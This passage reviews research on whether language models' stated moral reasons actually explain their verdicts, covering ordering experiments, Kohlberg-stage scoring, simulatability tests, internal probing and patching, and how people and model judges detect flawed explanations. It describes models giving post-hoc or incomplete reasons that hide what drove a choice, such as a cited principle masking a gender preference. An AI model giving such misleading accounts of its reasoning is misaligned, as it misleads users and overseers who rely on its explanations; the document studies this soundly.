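A model could give the same reasons as most people in every case and still reach its verdicts in some other way. This matters when the facts change. If the model says the man shouldn't take the ladder because his neighbour refused, readers will expect it to approve if she later agrees. But if something else produced the verdict, the model may still condemn him.

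Training does little to stop a model from giving a reason that doesn't explain its verdict, because training mostly shapes the text of the reason. The human reasons a model learns from may also have been produced after the judgment, as Haidt argued. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of how models explain denied requests, cites earlier findings that models leave out hints that influenced their answers and that the concepts they name can differ from the ones that change the output.

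A true reason can also mislead if it is incomplete. Suppose the neighbour has refused permission, and the man plans to send his teenage son up the ladder, which has a cracked rung. The refusal and the danger to the son both contribute to the model's answer of "wrong", but it gives only the refusal as its reason. If the man then gets permission, the model still answers "wrong", for a second reason that its first answer did not indicate.

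Researchers look for such gaps in three ways:

| Test | How it works on the ladder story | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two orders | Ask for the reason before the verdict, then ask for it afterwards in a fresh conversation | The verdict may change too, so the two reasons may not explain the same decision |
| Predict altered cases | Show someone the verdict and reason, then have them guess the model's answer if the neighbour had agreed | A reason can help with prediction without having caused the verdict |
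| Intervene inside the model | Copy internal activity from a story where she agreed into one where she refused, and see whether the verdict changes | It requires access to the model's internals and may reveal little about the written reason |

### Reasoning before and explaining after

A reason written after the verdict can't have influenced it. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared reasons written before the verdict with reasons written after it, using 640 versions of the trolley problem. In each version, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model chooses which of two groups to save. The groups vary in size, age, gender, fitness and social status.

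A model judge sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight are about consequences, such as saving more lives or protecting people who will contribute more in the future. The other eight are about duties, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The first score below is the share of reasons about consequences minus the share about duties. The second ranges from 0 (the model always saves the smaller group) to 1 (it always saves the larger group).

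| Order | Consequences minus duties | Saving the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, then choice | 0.052 | 0.792 |
| Choice, then reason | 0.230 | 0.641 |

Explanations written after the choice clearly leaned further towards consequences than the reasoning before it. Samway and colleagues describe that earlier reasoning as favouring duties, but their averages don't quite support this. A score of 0.052 means that about 53% of the reasons concerned consequences and 47% concerned duties. Duties were more common in the dilemmas about gender and social status, while consequences were much more common in those about age.

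Models that chose first appealed more to consequences than models that reasoned first, yet they saved fewer people. That is possible because "consequences" covers more than the number of lives. A model might save one doctor instead of five criminals and then cite the doctor's future contribution. Samway and colleagues suspect that models choosing first rely on learned associations with groups of people and then construct a justification. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Because the two orders led to different choices, the experiment also doesn't compare two explanations of the same choice. Comparing reasons only where both orders produced the same choice would come closer to doing that.

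Samway and colleagues also found that, across models, the reasons given before a choice correlated more strongly with how often a model saved the larger group than the reasons given afterwards did. This fits the idea that earlier reasoning is more faithful, though they say they can't establish causality. Because the correlation compares models with one another, it could arise if models that save more people also tend to mention numbers more, even if mentioning them doesn't affect any single choice.

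In five of six comparisons, models trained to reason at length gave more reasons about consequences than similar models prompted to think step by step. Talk of duty therefore isn't good evidence of real deliberation.

A model asked to give its reason first may still give its verdict early. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva define "early commitment" as taking a side before examining the other, within the first third of the analysis (excluding any summary of the story). If a model calls the man selfish in its opening line, the rest of its reasoning may be closer to an explanation after the fact.

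### Uniformly high-minded reasons

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described moral development as a sequence of six stages, defined by the kind of reason a person gives. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, used his stages to sort more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. The ladder examples here are invented:

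| Stages | What the reasons appeal to | Ladder example | Models | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Punishment and self-interest | He might get caught | 1% | About 15% |
| 3–4 | Social expectations and rules | People should ask before they borrow | 13% | About 65% |
| 5–6 | Abstract principles | She has the right to decide who uses her things | 86% | About 20% |

The profiles barely varied between dilemmas, with the average stage ranging from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no statistically significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it.

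Kohlberg's stages are a reasonable way to detect a uniform style, but a poor test of whether a model responds to the details of a case. A stage describes the type of principle behind a reason, not the facts the reason relies on. A model could defend the ladder rescue because a child's life outweighs property, and condemn the gutter cleaning because the neighbour has a right to refuse. Both reasons would fit the story, but both would probably count as Stage 5 or 6.

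Kasat and colleagues base their claim of near-identical profiles on an intraclass correlation above 0.90, which has a similar limit. The version they describe leaves out differences between dilemmas that are common to all the models. If every model used lower stages for broken promises than for the trolley problem, the correlation could still be above 0.90. The narrow range of averages is better evidence of uniformity.

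The high scores may be partly circular, as Kasat and colleagues acknowledge. Training often rewards talk of rights and dignity, which also defines the highest stages. The judges that assigned the stages were language models with similar training, and no human annotators checked them. Responses rated at higher stages were also denser and more complex, so the scores may partly reflect style.

The comparison with people is weak too. No people answered the same dilemmas under the same conditions as the models, and part of the human baseline is attributed to the Moral Machine experiment, which collected people's choices about car crashes but not their reasons. Kohlberg's theory also concerns how people develop from childhood, so skipping the lower stages doesn't show that a model fails to reason.

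The mismatches between argument and choice are more relevant to faithfulness. Arguments and choices were strongly associated overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but some models paired high-stage arguments with choices that the researchers considered typical of lower stages. This mismatch was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. It resembles the pseudo-deliberation that Rakshit and colleagues reported in models, where their advice did not follow their principled reasoning.

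An action doesn't have a stage in the way that a reason does. Someone can leave the ladder alone out of fear of getting caught or out of respect for the neighbour's rights. A high-stage reason may therefore be consistent with a supposedly low-stage choice. If a model's stated reason supports saving the child but its verdict is "wrong", the two contradict each other on any theory, and counting these contradictions would make a stronger test.

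### Whether the reason helps predict the next answer

If a reason reflects how a model decides, knowing it should help people predict what the model will do when the case changes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers select a similar case that differs in one or two features.
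3. Another model, the predictor, sees the original question, the answer and the new case, and guesses how the first model will answer it.
4. The predictor guesses again after also reading the explanation.
5. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each guess was right.

Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A_with and A_without are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. A gain of 1 would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, 0 would mean that they didn't help, and a negative gain would mean that they misled the predictor.

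Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Explanations improved prediction for every model, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5% when averaged over five predictors. This is evidence against dismissing stated reasons as uninformative.

The benefit was much smaller for moral choices. Averaged over all the models, the gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on Moral Machine cases, the lowest of the seven datasets. If predictors got 75 out of 100 cases right without explanations, a 42.8% gain would add about eleven correct predictions, and a 6.0% gain would add one or two.

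Models may disclose less about how they make moral choices, or the considerations behind those choices may be harder to put into words. The comparison isn't exact, because Moral Machine cases have a different structure and the researchers had to process them separately. Moral Machine is also the only moral dataset in the study, and its car crashes are very different from everyday disputes about ladders. Still, the 6.0% deserves more weight than the overall average in judging whether moral rationales are faithful.

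In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. The stated principle explains only the first choice, while a preference for sparing women would explain both. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Across the study, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong.

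Some failures occur because a model gives different answers to the same question, and no explanation could make that variation predictable. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimate that a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach a gain of 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were more useful for prediction in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from other models still provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the predictive value comes from reasons that any capable model could suggest for that answer.

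Successful prediction also doesn't prove that a reason caused the verdict. The model that answers "not wrong" whenever the word "emergency" appears might give danger to life as its reason. That reason would help predict the verdict in most cases, because the word and the danger usually appear together. The test exposes the shortcut only if it includes cases where one appears without the other, such as the ladder standing beside an emergency generator.

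### What internal studies add

Looking inside a model could, in principle, show what its verdict depended on. Two 2026 studies use this approach on moral judgments, but neither traces a written reason to the verdict it accompanies.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had models reason in four steps. For each step, a model judge divided 100 points among five ethical theories. The leading theory changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of the moves from one step to the next, and it stayed the same throughout in only about one answer in six.

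These shifts between theories are less erratic than they sound, because the leading theory often received only about 35 of the 100 points, and a small change of emphasis could put another theory ahead. The prompt also told models to look at the case from multiple perspectives in the third step, where all three models analysed moved towards utilitarianism. Mixing theories can be useful. In a separate experiment, structured reasoning reached 60.8% accuracy when models could draw on any theory and 53.4% when they had to use just one.

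The researchers then trained a simple program, called a probe, to estimate the mix of theories in a step from the model's internal numbers. The probe did better than a baseline that used only the step's position. But the researchers took those numbers after the model had written each step, so the probe may have detected what the model had just written rather than what would determine its verdict.

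Intervening on a model is a stronger test than reading what it writes. Huang and colleagues used activation steering, which Sauter and Schirmer also tried, to push two models towards keeping to one theory. Before steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they kept to one theory than when they switched. Steering widened this advantage in Qwen2.5-72B, from 2.8 to 4.0 points, and removed it in Llama-3.3-70B, from 1.3 to −0.2. The steered models were also compressed and the originals weren't, which could have contributed to the differences. The results don't establish that the theories named in the text control the verdict.

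In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined how 14 open models form short verdicts. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or so, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs concerned prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the use of evidence. Five annotators checked which standard each pair involved, and 227 pairs remained.

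The study focused on attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier words. The researchers ran the worse phrase through a model but replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase. They then measured how far the verdict moved. If e_h is the effect of replacing head h, that head's share of the total is

share_h = |e_h| / Σ |e_k|

where the sum runs over all heads k in the model. In each model, they had already identified ten heads that moved moral answers. If those heads were specifically moral, their combined share should be larger for moral pairs than for the other norms. When the prompt contained the word "morally", the ratio between the two shares was 1.00, and without the word it was 0.90. The same heads helped a model judge cruelty, rudeness and carelessness.

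Outside these pairs, removing the heads also reduced the difference between models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from ETHICS by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for removing ten random heads. But the models did represent which norm was at stake. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they favoured the annotators' standard for 81% to 92% of prompts. In seven of the eight models tested, weakening the internal pattern linked to moral words reduced moral preferences by a few percent.

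Shared components don't make a written reason false. A person might use one general ability to judge both theft and bad manners and still be right that the theft was wrong because it had a victim. The reason is about which information mattered, while the ten heads help turn that information into a verdict. Liga and colleagues also measured only the next word after a short phrase, so they had no written reasons to compare with the heads. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, and larger assistants may work differently.

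Their other main result is that labels for internal patterns can be misleading. Some patterns had looked moral because they were active for moral prompts and inactive for neutral ones. Most of these were responding to the word "morally", and they responded almost as strongly to a phrase about a harvest if it ended with that word.

A more direct test would combine the two kinds of evidence. After a model gives a verdict on the gutter cleaning and cites the refusal as its reason, researchers could replace its internal activity at the words "she refused" with activity from a version of the case in which she agreed, then have it judge again. A changed verdict would support the stated reason, while an unchanged one would suggest that the reason was false or incomplete, provided the replacement had removed the information about her refusal.

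### What readers and model judges miss

Most users can't run such tests and will judge a rationale by reading it. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied how well 800 people do this. Each person saw one moral scenario, presented in an image and text, with a model's verdict and explanation. Some explanations were sound, while others left out an important step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. Participants said whether the explanation contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

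| Explanation | Share who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |

Omissions were by far the hardest errors to notice. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the participant missed it and still reported high agreement or trust, about twice the rate for the other two errors. Some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, which wouldn't always be a mistake, but the missing step could also be something important, such as the neighbour's refusal.

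Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). People who agreed more were also somewhat less likely to report an error. Agreement may make readers less careful, but noticing an error may also make them agree less, and participants answered the question about errors first. Park and colleagues don't claim to know which causes which. Their firmer result is that people who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who read a sound explanation.

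A confident tone lowered the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5% but did not change their trust. These figures appear to include explanations without errors, because the average for flawed explanations alone would be about 58%. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer people reporting errors that weren't there, although the effect was strongest for omissions.

Six model judges also missed omissions more often than contradictions, catching 30% to 68% of omissions and 70% to 94% of contradictions. The wording of the prompt made a large difference. In a comparison of three prompts, detection of omissions rose from 31% with a general question about errors to 79% with a prompt that described the types of error, while false alarms stayed at 20% of sound explanations. Asking specifically about omissions raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%.

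A reader could find all these errors by comparing the text with the scenario. An unfaithful rationale may contain none of them. GPT-5.2's appeal to not taking active measures reads well on its own, and the problem is visible only in the swapped case.

### An order for the checks

Someone deciding whether to rely on a rationale can start with the cheapest checks and stop when one fails:

1. Cover the verdict, read the reason, and write down which verdict it supports. Then look for a missing fact, since a general search for errors tends to overlook omissions.
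2. Change the fact that the reason relies on and ask again several times. If the neighbour now agrees and the model still answers "wrong", the reason is false or incomplete.
3. Keep that fact and change details that the reason treats as irrelevant, such as the man's gender or the wording of the refusal. The verdict should stay the same.
4. Ask for the reason first in some conversations and the verdict first in others. If the verdicts differ, an explanation from one order can't be used to account for a decision made in the other.
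5. For a system that will judge many cases, measure the gain in prediction on cases of the same kind. Include explanations from another model for comparison.
6. Use internal tests when the model is open, the stakes justify the work, and the earlier checks leave a specific doubt to settle.

If changing the fact a reason cites doesn't change the verdict, the reason may still be a good argument that users can weigh on its merits, but they shouldn't use it to predict how the model will judge the next case.
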